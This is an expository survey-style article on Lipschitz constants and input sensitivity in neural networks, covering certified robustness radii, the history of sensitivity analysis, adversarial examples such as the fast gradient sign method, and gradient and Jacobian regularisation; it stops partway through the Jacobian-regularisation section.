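# Lipschitz bounds and input sensitivity in neural networks, and the robustness they certify

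## What a Lipschitz constant measures and how it certifies a prediction

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast the function can change. If the constant is L, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). As Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant, he first wrote down a more general form of the condition in an 1864 study of Fourier series. About a decade later he used it to show when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

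A neural network's Lipschitz constant measures the worst-case sensitivity of its output to changes in its input. If the constant is small, a small change to the input cannot have a large effect on the output, even if an attacker picks the change. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, this can be used to prove that no change below a certain size will alter a given prediction.

### Classifiers, distances and adversarial examples

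A neural classifier turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score for each class, then picks the class with the highest score. Many papers call these scores logits. F is the score function, and F_i(x) is the score of class i. Many networks end with a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities, but the analysis can leave it out because it keeps the scores in the same order.

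The scores change continuously as the input moves, but the predicted class jumps at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so researchers use "Lipschitz classifier" to mean a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier picks a different class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term for images with alterations too faint to see. The size of an alteration depends on the distance measure, and the two most common are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255,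 and someone changes 400 of them by one step each, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an ℓ2 size of √400/255, or about 0.078.

A guarantee that is strong in one distance can be weak in the other. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) trained a network on 28 × 28-pixel images and could guarantee its prediction for the median test image against any change of ℓ2 size up to 1.02. In ℓ∞, that guarantee shrinks to 0.036, because changing all 784 pixels by that amount reaches the ℓ2 limit.

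### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for length in the chosen distance. This is the global constant, since the pairs range over the whole input space. A local Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works within a stated region, usually a ball around one input. It never exceeds the global constant and may be far smaller. A good classifier should be nearly flat around most inputs and steep only in the narrow zones between classes, and those zones alone set the global constant, which is why Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, preferred local ones.

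The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function with one input and one output is the steepest slope anywhere on its graph. With many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, replaces the slope. A small step δ from x changes the output by roughly the Jacobian at x times δ. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. The Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is therefore the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input.

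Other distances require the dual norm. For a function with a single output and gradient g, a small step δ changes the output by about g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. The dual norm of g is the largest value this sum can reach when δ has size 1. If size is measured in ℓ2, the best step points along g, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. If size is measured in ℓ∞, every coordinate can move by 1 independently in whichever direction raises the output, so the largest sum is the total of the absolute entries of g, which is its ℓ1 norm. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the resulting rule that the Lipschitz constant over a region, for distances in ℓp, is the largest ℓq norm of the gradient there. They extend it to networks with ReLU units, which have kinks, by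 using one-sided derivatives.

### From layers to a whole network

Nobody can inspect the Jacobian of a large network at every input. The layers, however, are simple, and the composition rule links their constants to that of the network. Suppose g is the first layer and f the second. The distance between f(g(x)) and f(g(x′)) is at most Lip(f) times the distance between g(x) and g(x′), which in turn is at most Lip(g) times the distance between x and x′. Therefore

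Lip(f ∘ g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g),

and the same argument runs through any number of layers.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a fixed bias. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on the matrix. In ℓ2 the constant is the matrix's spectral norm. In other distances it is the matching matrix norm, as Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues set out in *Parseval Networks* (2017). For ℓ∞ that is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row.

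Activation functions sit between the linear layers. The simplest is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU cannot push two numbers apart. If both are positive, their distance stays the same. If both are negative, both become zero. If one is negative and the other positive, the negative one moves up to zero, closer to the other. Since the ReLU treats each coordinate separately, it cannot increase the distance between vectors either, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Some activations can stretch distances slightly. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan give a constant of about 1.13 for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They give 1/4 for the sigmoid, whose constant some earlier work had listed as 1.

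For a plain ReLU network, multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices therefore gives an upper bound on the network's constant. This product bound takes little compute but is often very loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches most. It can also grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, their constants add instead of multiplying. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of some layer φ, has a constant of at most 1 + Lip(φ).

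### The certified radius

Let y be the class with the highest score at x, and let M be the margin, the highest score minus the runner-up's. Suppose that someone adds a perturbation δ to the input, and write Δ for the resulting change in the scores, so that Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x). By the definition of the Lipschitz constant,

‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

For the prediction to change, some rival class j has to catch up with y. The gap between the two was at least M to begin with, because j scored no higher than the runner-up. The perturbation narrows that gap by Δ_j − Δ_y, so j catches up only if

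Δ_j − Δ_y ≥ M.

Both Δ_j and Δ_y are coordinates of the vector Δ, so the sum of their squares is at most L²‖δ‖₂². For any two numbers a and b, (a − b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), with equality when one is the negative of the other. It follows that

Δ_j − Δ_y ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

If the right-hand side is smaller than M, no rival can catch up. The prediction is therefore safe from every perturbation with

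‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L).

The quantity on the right is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved it in this form. The √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the rival's score rises by as much as the winner's falls. Each score then moves by L‖δ‖₂/√2, and the gap closes by twice that, or √2·L‖δ‖₂. If only one score moved, the gap would close by at most L‖δ‖₂.

In other norms, the limit on how far two scores can move together is different, so the factor changes. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version, where 2^((p−1)/p) replaces √2 and L is the constant in the ℓp norm. For ℓ1 the factor is 1, because the two scores' movements add up to at most L‖δ‖. For ℓ∞ it is 2, because each score can independently move by the full L‖δ‖.

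Bounding the gap itself avoids the factor. Weng and colleagues treat each difference F_y − F_j as a function with its own Lipschitz constant L_j. On a graph of this difference, lines with slopes +L_j and −L_j through the current point form a double cone that contains the curve. The curve therefore cannot reach zero before the cone's lower edge does, at a distance of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_j. The smallest such distance over all rival classes is a certified radius. In ℓ2 it is at least M/(√2·L), since L_j never exceeds √2·L. A local constant can replace L_j, as in the gradient-based certificates of 2017 and 2018, but then the certified radius cannot exceed that of the ball in which the constant holds.

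Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes one run of the network, because the margin can be computed from the scores. An overestimate of L gives a smaller but still valid radius, whereas an underestimate can certify a radius within which the prediction changes. The margin alone does not show how robust a prediction is, because multiplying every score by ten increases both the margin and the Lipschitz constant tenfold and leaves the radius unchanged.

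### A worked example

Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes, whose scores are

F₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and F₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the point (1, 0.5) the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The first class wins with a margin of 1.

The weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both of its singular values are √2. The ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so the product bound is √2. The exact Lipschitz constant is also √2, because the network applies only the matrix wherever both units are active. The certified radius is 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5.

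The certificate here equals the true distance to the decision boundary, so it could not be any larger. While both units are on, the scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ tie when x₂ = 0. The nearest such point is (1, 0), which is 0.5 away, and just beyond it the second class has the higher score. On the way from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0), the first score falls from 1.5 to 1 while the second rises from 0.5 to 1, which is the equal and opposite movement that the √2 allows for.

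At most points the certified radius matches the distance to the nearest tie less closely. At (0.5, 2), the scores are 2.5 and 0 and the certified radius is 1.25, but the nearest tie is about 1.77 away. The second unit is off at this point, so at first only one score responds to a perturbation, and the gap between the scores closes more slowly than in the worst case used in the formula.

The certified radius also depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, this network has a constant of 2, the row sum of absolute weights, so the general formula gives a radius of 1/(2 · 2) = 0.25 at (1, 0.5). The true ℓ∞ distance is 0.5. Bounding the gap F₁ − F₂ directly gives this full distance, because the gap has a constant of 2 in ℓ∞ and the radius is therefore 1/2.

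### Robustness, certification and verification

A classifier is robust at an input, for a radius ε, if every input within distance ε gets the same class. It is certifiable if a computation on the model can return a nonzero radius for which this provably holds. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but if its margins are small, the certified radii are small too.

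A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. If a network confidently misclassifies a cat as a dog, a certificate proves only that the network will also classify every image within the certified radius as a dog. A classifier that always gives the same answer is stable at every radius. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated ε. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. This is a lower bound on the share of images that are correctly classified and robust at that radius, since some of the other 30 correctly classified images may be robust at 0.5 even though their certified radius is smaller.

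A verifier is given a classifier, an input and a radius ε, and has to establish whether the classifier is robust within that radius. A complete verifier always returns yes or no, with a counterexample if the answer is no. An incomplete one may return "unknown". Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Running a complete verifier repeatedly, halving the range of possible radii each time, could in principle produce a certified radius. A Lipschitz certificate gives its radius without this search, but it doesn't show whether the prediction changes just outside that radius or only much further away.

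An attack searches for adversarial examples. The distance from the input to any example it finds is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, while a certificate gives a lower bound. A failed attack does not prove that the prediction is robust, because a better search might have found an example.

The same limit applies to adversarial training, a common defence that trains a network on the most damaging perturbations a search can find within a ball around each training input. Because the search is approximate, the training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee about perturbations the search missed.

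## From average sensitivity to the worst case, 1960s to 2015

Engineers measured the sensitivity of neural networks for decades before anyone used it to certify a prediction. They worried about random errors from imprecise hardware and noisy measurements, so they mostly calculated the average effect on the output. Adversarial examples made the worst case matter more, because an attacker can pick the most harmful perturbation.

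### Errors in weights and inputs

*Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* (Yeung, Cloete and colleagues, 2010) traces the field to the 1960s, when the Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow studied how often a network would misclassify its input if its weights were slightly wrong. His networks consisted of Adalines, which multiply each input by an adjustable weight, add up the results and output +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum (Widrow and Lehr, *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, 1990). An error in the weights changes the output only if it pushes the sum across zero, so the natural measure of sensitivity was the probability that the output would flip.

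Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, derived an approximation of this probability for large layered networks of Adalines. The probability rises with the percentage error in the weights and with the number of layers. It hardly depends on the number of weights per neuron or neurons per layer, as long as both are around 100 or more. This is plausible because random errors partly cancel. If an Adaline has n inputs of ±1, and its weights and their errors are random, the weighted sum and the error in that sum both typically grow like √n, so their ratio stays the same. If an attacker chose the weight errors so that they all pushed the sum in one direction, the error in the sum would grow like n.

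Choi and Choi (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*, studied networks with smooth activations, where a small error changes the output slightly instead of flipping it. They derived formulas for the effect of weight or input errors at one specific input, then extended them to arbitrary inputs. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same input-output mapping, so a designer who can measure sensitivity can choose a set that tolerates errors well. In simulations, the formulas agreed well with the measured effect of small weight errors.

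Much of this theory assumed random weights. In *Sensitivity of trained neural networks with threshold functions*, Oh and Lee (1994) analysed a trained network of Adalines that recognised handwritten digits and found its sensitivity very different from that of a network with random weights.

### The Jacobian as a tool for choosing inputs

For smooth networks, the Jacobian gives the effect of any small input change. Fu and Chen (1993) derived the Jacobian for multilayer networks in *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, and used it to study how the weights, activations and number of layers affect generalisation and error correction.

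Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used the Jacobian to find out which measurements a model could do without. In the method, which Zurada developed with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, the entry S_ki is the derivative of output k with respect to input i. For a network with one hidden layer, the whole matrix is

S = O′ · W · Y′ · V,

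where V holds the weights into the hidden layer and W the weights out of it. Y′ and O′ are diagonal matrices with the slopes of the activation functions in the hidden and output layers. These slopes depend on the input, so each training example has its own S. To get one number per entry, the researchers considered the root mean square over all examples, the mean absolute value and the maximum. They then ranked the inputs by their largest effect on any output, looked for the widest gap in the ranking, deleted the inputs below it and retrained the network.

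They tried this on 81 artificial examples with four inputs, the last of which affected neither output. The method identified that input as unnecessary, and a network without it trained to the same accuracy in fewer cycles. When the researchers deleted an input that the method had marked as necessary, the mean squared error stayed at about 0.25, above the target of 0.001.

They had reservations about the maximum because a few unclear examples in a large training set can raise it and make a useless input look important, whereas an average smooths them out. In a second test, with 20 inputs and noisy data, the maximum left no gap wide enough for the rule to delete anything. Rare extremes were a nuisance for this purpose, but a robustness guarantee must account for them. The maximum is still not a Lipschitz constant, since it is calculated only on the training examples and by varying one input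 at a time.

Sensitivity was a middling guide to which inputs matter. *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods* (Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, 2000) gives a ranking of sixteen selection methods. The five based on output sensitivity placed between joint fifth and joint tenth. The top-ranked method held each input at a fixed value and measured how much the network's performance fell. A derivative describes only a very small change, so an input with a slight slope at the data can still matter a great deal over its full range.

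### Averaging over inputs and noise

Zeng and Yeung (2001), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron to input and weight perturbations*, defined sensitivity as the expected output error over all inputs and weights in a given interval. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2008), in *Computation of two-layer perceptron networks' sensitivity to input perturbation*, used the expected absolute deviation over all possible inputs. For a network f with one output, that kind of definition reads

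sensitivity = E[ |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ],

where E stands for the average over the inputs x. If the perturbation δ is random noise, E averages over δ as well.

Both averages can be small even when some changes are large. Suppose a perturbation moves the output by 1 for one input in a hundred and has no effect on the rest. The sensitivity is then 0.01. For the average over δ, suppose f(x) = x₁ + … + x₁₀ and each of the ten coordinates moves up or down by 0.1 at random. Most of the movements cancel, and the average absolute change in the output is about 0.25. The output changes by 1 only if all ten coordinates move the same way, which happens in 2 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns. The Lipschitz constant replaces both averages with a maximum.

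The two kinds of measure can also respond differently to depth. Zeng and Yeung found that the expected error has an upper limit that depends on the number of layers and neurons. They were surprised that adding layers could reduce the error at first and then leave it almost constant. The product bound can grow exponentially with depth.

### Double backpropagation

A network that overreacts to small input changes may also do badly on new data. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, therefore trained networks to react less. They added a penalty on the input gradient to the usual training error E, so that the quantity to minimise became

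E + λ · ‖∂E/∂x‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary backpropagation computes how the error changes with each weight. Here the same backward pass continues down to the inputs to obtain ∂E/∂x, and a second pass works out how to change the weights so that this gradient shrinks.

Weight decay, an older method, penalises large weights. In a linear model this also limits the derivatives, but in a nonlinear network the size of the weights does not always match the size of the derivatives. Double backpropagation penalises the derivatives instead. Drucker and Le Cun reported that it significantly improved generalisation on several architectures and test sets, especially for architectures that already performed very well. The weights were smaller than with ordinary training, and the neurons operated more often in the nearly linear part of their activation functions.

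Drucker and Le Cun's gradient penalty applies only at the training examples, and training minimises its average over them. It does not bound the gradient anywhere else, so it cannot certify robustness. They wanted to lower test error and did not consider attackers.

### Worst-case gain

Control engineers already had a worst-case measure, the gain of a system, which is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all input signals. George Zames's small-gain theorem of 1966 shows that a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, because any disturbance then shrinks on each trip round the loop. An average gain would not be enough, because one signal that grows on every trip can destabilise the loop. Incremental gain, which compares the difference between two outputs with the difference between their inputs, is a Lipschitz constant. The gains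 in the theorem multiply by the same composition rule that gives the product bound for a neural network.

Some neural network researchers also studied worst cases. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, found that when a single hidden neuron fails, the output error can be much larger than if the neuron had output zero. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) introduced "maximum sensitivity", the largest output deviation that a bounded disturbance around one input can cause. Because maximum sensitivity limits how far the output can move between simulated inputs, a finite set of simulations can cover an infinite set of inputs.

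### The search for adversarial examples

In image recognition, random noise had seemed a reasonable test of stability. Researchers expected an accurate network to still recognise a car after a slight change to the photograph. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image x and a target class l, they sought the perturbation r that minimises ‖r‖₂ while the network assigns x + r to class l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

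Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a combination of two terms,

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss term rewards changes that make the network favour class l, and the other term penalises their size. The researchers solved the problem for different values of c using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to find a small perturbation that still produced the target label. This works because the network is differentiable, so the search can use the gradient to determine which way to change each pixel, which random sampling cannot do.

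The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. The networks included small classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For AlexNet, the distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two steps on the 256-step brightness scale.

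Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes, so a test with random noise would have made these networks look very stable. An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified every training image after adversarial changes that averaged 0.065 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. In one comparison, 51% of the images were still classified correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

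Many of the adversarial examples also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. They made adversarial versions of the test images for one network and scaled up the changes to 0.1 per pixel. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of test images with random noise of the same size. The changes must therefore rely on something both networks had learned, though they shared no training images.

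### Layer bounds for AlexNet

To see where the instability might come from, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight weight layers. For a fully connected layer, the bound is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. Because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the image, a Fourier transform can split its enormous matrix into one small matrix for each spatial frequency. The layer's spectral norm is the largest singular value among these small matrices.

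| Layer | Upper bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Szegedy and colleagues list the layer bounds and state the rule for multiplying them, but don't give the product, which is about 793,000. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, have a constant of at most 1, so they don't increase the product. Contrast-normalisation layers have their own factor, which the table omits.

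This number is useless as a certificate. With a margin M of 10 between the two highest scores, the formula M/(√2 · L) gives a radius of about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one brightness step in one pixel, which has size 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 1 if they run from 0 to 255. Both sizes are larger than the radius, so the certified ball contains no other 8-bit image.

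As Szegedy and colleagues point out, the large product is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that AlexNet is fragile. Such a bound can be far above the true constant. Suppose one linear layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product bound is 100, but the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues knew that AlexNet was fragile because they had found adversarial examples for it.

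A small bound, however, rules out adversarial examples within the certified radius. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and later researchers designed layers that keep the bound small.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, each very improbable but so densely scattered that almost every image has one nearby. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler cause, which is that networks behave too much like linear functions and their inputs have many dimensions.

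Take a single linear unit with weights w. If the input changes by η, the output changes by w·η. When no coordinate may change by more than ε, the most effective choice is η = ε · sign(w), which moves every input in the direction that raises the output. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the output changes by

ε · m · n.

The limit ε on each coordinate stays fixed as n grows, but the effect on the output keeps adding up.

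A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and each input changes by 8/255, or about 0.031. The aligned perturbation changes the output by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, which is about 0.96. If the signs of the input changes are random, their contributions mostly cancel and the typical output change is 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The two perturbations have the same size in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but the aligned one has √3,072 ≈ 55 times the effect. Only about one random sign pattern in 30 million would reach a tenth of the aligned change, which helps explain why Gaussian noise had revealed so little.

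The unit's Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ changes to its input is the sum of its absolute weights, 30.72. The aligned perturbation changes the output by the most this constant allows, while random noise almost never comes close to that limit.

A deep network is not linear, but its loss has a gradient at every input where it is differentiable. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss J as if it were linear around the input and applied the same rule:

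η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation, whereas the earlier search had to solve an optimisation problem for each image. The method finds the most damaging perturbation exactly for logistic regression, which has a single linear unit, but only approximates it for a deep network.

It worked well enough to support their argument. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 is large, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after such a change. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph they had chosen.

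The linear view also gave a reason to doubt that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the gradient-sign direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. If the direction matters more than the exact point, networks with similar weights should share adversarial examples. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored points and is much less linear, matched the maxout network's wrong class in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

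Training on random noise did not help much against gradient-sign examples. Maxout networks trained on images with a random ±ε added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of them, and networks trained with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Training on gradient-sign examples instead reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the larger network that achieved this was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it was wrong. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector, so it seldom moves an image in the direction in which the network is weak.

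### Does vulnerability grow with the number of inputs?

The formula ε · m · n makes vulnerability proportional to the number of inputs n only if the average weight m stays fixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected for the fact that m shrinks as n grows. Standard initialisation makes the weights of a neuron with d inputs about 1/√d in size, so that its output keeps the same typical magnitude whatever the value of d. The aligned change is then about ε · d/√d, or ε√d.

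For 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that comes to about 1.7. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many inputs, so the change is seven times as large, about 12. With random signs, the change stays near 0.03 at both sizes. Adding inputs therefore makes a neuron with such weights far more sensitive to an attacker's changes but not to random noise.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. The proof does not cover residual networks, and its assumptions about the weights fail once training begins, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. Copying pixels adds inputs but no information, so the task stayed the same. Accuracy also stayed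 the same, but the gradients still grew like √d and the networks became easier to attack.

The dependence on dimension weakened and eventually disappeared when the researchers trained against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps inside the allowed ball, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. On real high-resolution photographs, this training balanced accuracy and robustness better at full size than after shrinking the images, which suggests that extra pixels can help if they carry information.

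Other researchers attribute this vulnerability to the data. Gilmer and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues showed that robust classification gets harder with dimension when the data are spread out evenly, for example over concentric spheres. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that images are not spread out this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. Their experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 images supports this view, since vulnerability rose with the number of inputs even though the content stayed fixed. The experiment does not rule out that the data also contribute in other settings.

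*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes the linear explanation and instead attributes adversarial examples to a decision boundary that tilts so that it passes close to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region where its activation pattern, the record of which units are on and off, stays the same. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its gradient-sign version would lie in the same region. In the test, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction.

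That result refutes the claim that networks are exactly linear over the distance an attacker covers. They could still be approximately linear, since a function with many small kinks can rise at a fairly steady rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method they used. However, those attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, and a gradient is most reliable over short distances. At 8/255, or about 3%, the kinks can make it less reliable.

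An attacker may also control only some of the inputs. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) examines attacks confined to a subspace of the input space. In the linear example above, an attacker who can change only 300 of the 3,072 inputs can move the output by 0.094, over five times the typical effect of changing all 3,072 with random signs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also connected adversarial training to double backpropagation. For small ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of its gradient, so training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed examples approximately amounts to adding ε/2 times that norm to the loss. For ℓ2 perturbations, the norm is the gradient length that Drucker and Le Cun penalised in 1992. For the gradient sign method, it is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. On CIFAR-10, training with these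 penalties and training on perturbed examples produced networks with nearly the same accuracy and vulnerability. However, the gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, so small gradients during training can make a network seem more stable on new inputs than it is.

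## Local gradients as defence, certificate and estimate, 2016 to 2018

After the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers revived the gradient penalty of double backpropagation as a defence. Others used gradients to prove that a prediction is stable, or to estimate how stable it is. The penalty acts only at the training images, but a proof must cover every point within the certified radius.

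### Penalising the gradient of the loss

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained image classifiers to minimise

H + λ · ‖∇ₓH‖₂²,

where H is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits, to first order, how much a small perturbation of a training image can raise the loss.

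The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and images of letters. Each network was attacked with gradient-sign examples made for it and for every other network. The penalised networks resisted examples made for other networks well. Adversarial training used perturbations of 0.3 per pixel, and when perturbations were larger than this, the penalised networks generally did better than the adversarially trained ones. However, they seemed vulnerable when the attacker used their own gradients. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

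In a pilot study, eleven people looked at MNIST digits that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. They agreed with the wrong answer for 16.4% of the images that fooled a penalised network and 2.0% of those that fooled an undefended one, so fooling the penalised network more often involved changing the digit people saw.

A loss gradient can also be small for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores is k · x₁, and the input has x₁ = 1. The decision boundary is then at distance 1 for every k. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−k·x₁)), and its gradient at this input has size k/(1 + e^k). Quadrupling the scores, from k = 5 to k = 20, shrinks the gradient from 0.033 to 0.00000004, a factor of about 800,000, without moving the boundary.

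### Penalising the Jacobian of the scores

A penalty on the gradients of the scores closes this loophole, because larger scores have larger gradients. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, used the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They minimised

H + λ · √( Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F² ),

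where the sum runs over the training images. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a small value limits how far the network can stretch a tiny perturbation of that image in any direction.

If the scores were exactly linear around x, the distance to the decision boundary would be at least

M / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖_F).

This resembles the certified radius, but uses the Jacobian at one point in place of the Lipschitz constant. It is an approximation because the Jacobian changes between that point and the decision boundary.

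Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained each network normally, then continued with the Jacobian penalty. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundary as flat, steps towards the nearest part of it and repeats until the prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation that DeepFool needed averaged 1.21% of the image's ℓ2 length without a defence, 1.43% with the loss-gradient penalty and 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training raised the average to 6.03%. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the undefended network's 88.79%. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty raised the average from 20.67% to 34.24%, and accuracy fell from 99.08% to 98.44%. The Jacobian penalty did less well on MNIST against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, and the loss-gradient penalty did better.

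They also measured the Jacobian away from the data. In the undefended MNIST network, its average norm was 0.14 at the original images and 0.188 at the perturbed ones. The penalty cut these figures to 0.032 and 0.055. The norm therefore rose by about 75% between the original image and the adversarial example with the penalty, compared with 34% without it. The larger rise may be partly because the attack had to go further, but it makes a formula that uses only the Jacobian at the original image less reliable.

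An exact Jacobian penalty needs one backward pass for each class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimated it from random directions instead. If v is a random unit vector in the space of the C scores, then

‖J‖_F² = C · E[ ‖vᵀJ‖² ],

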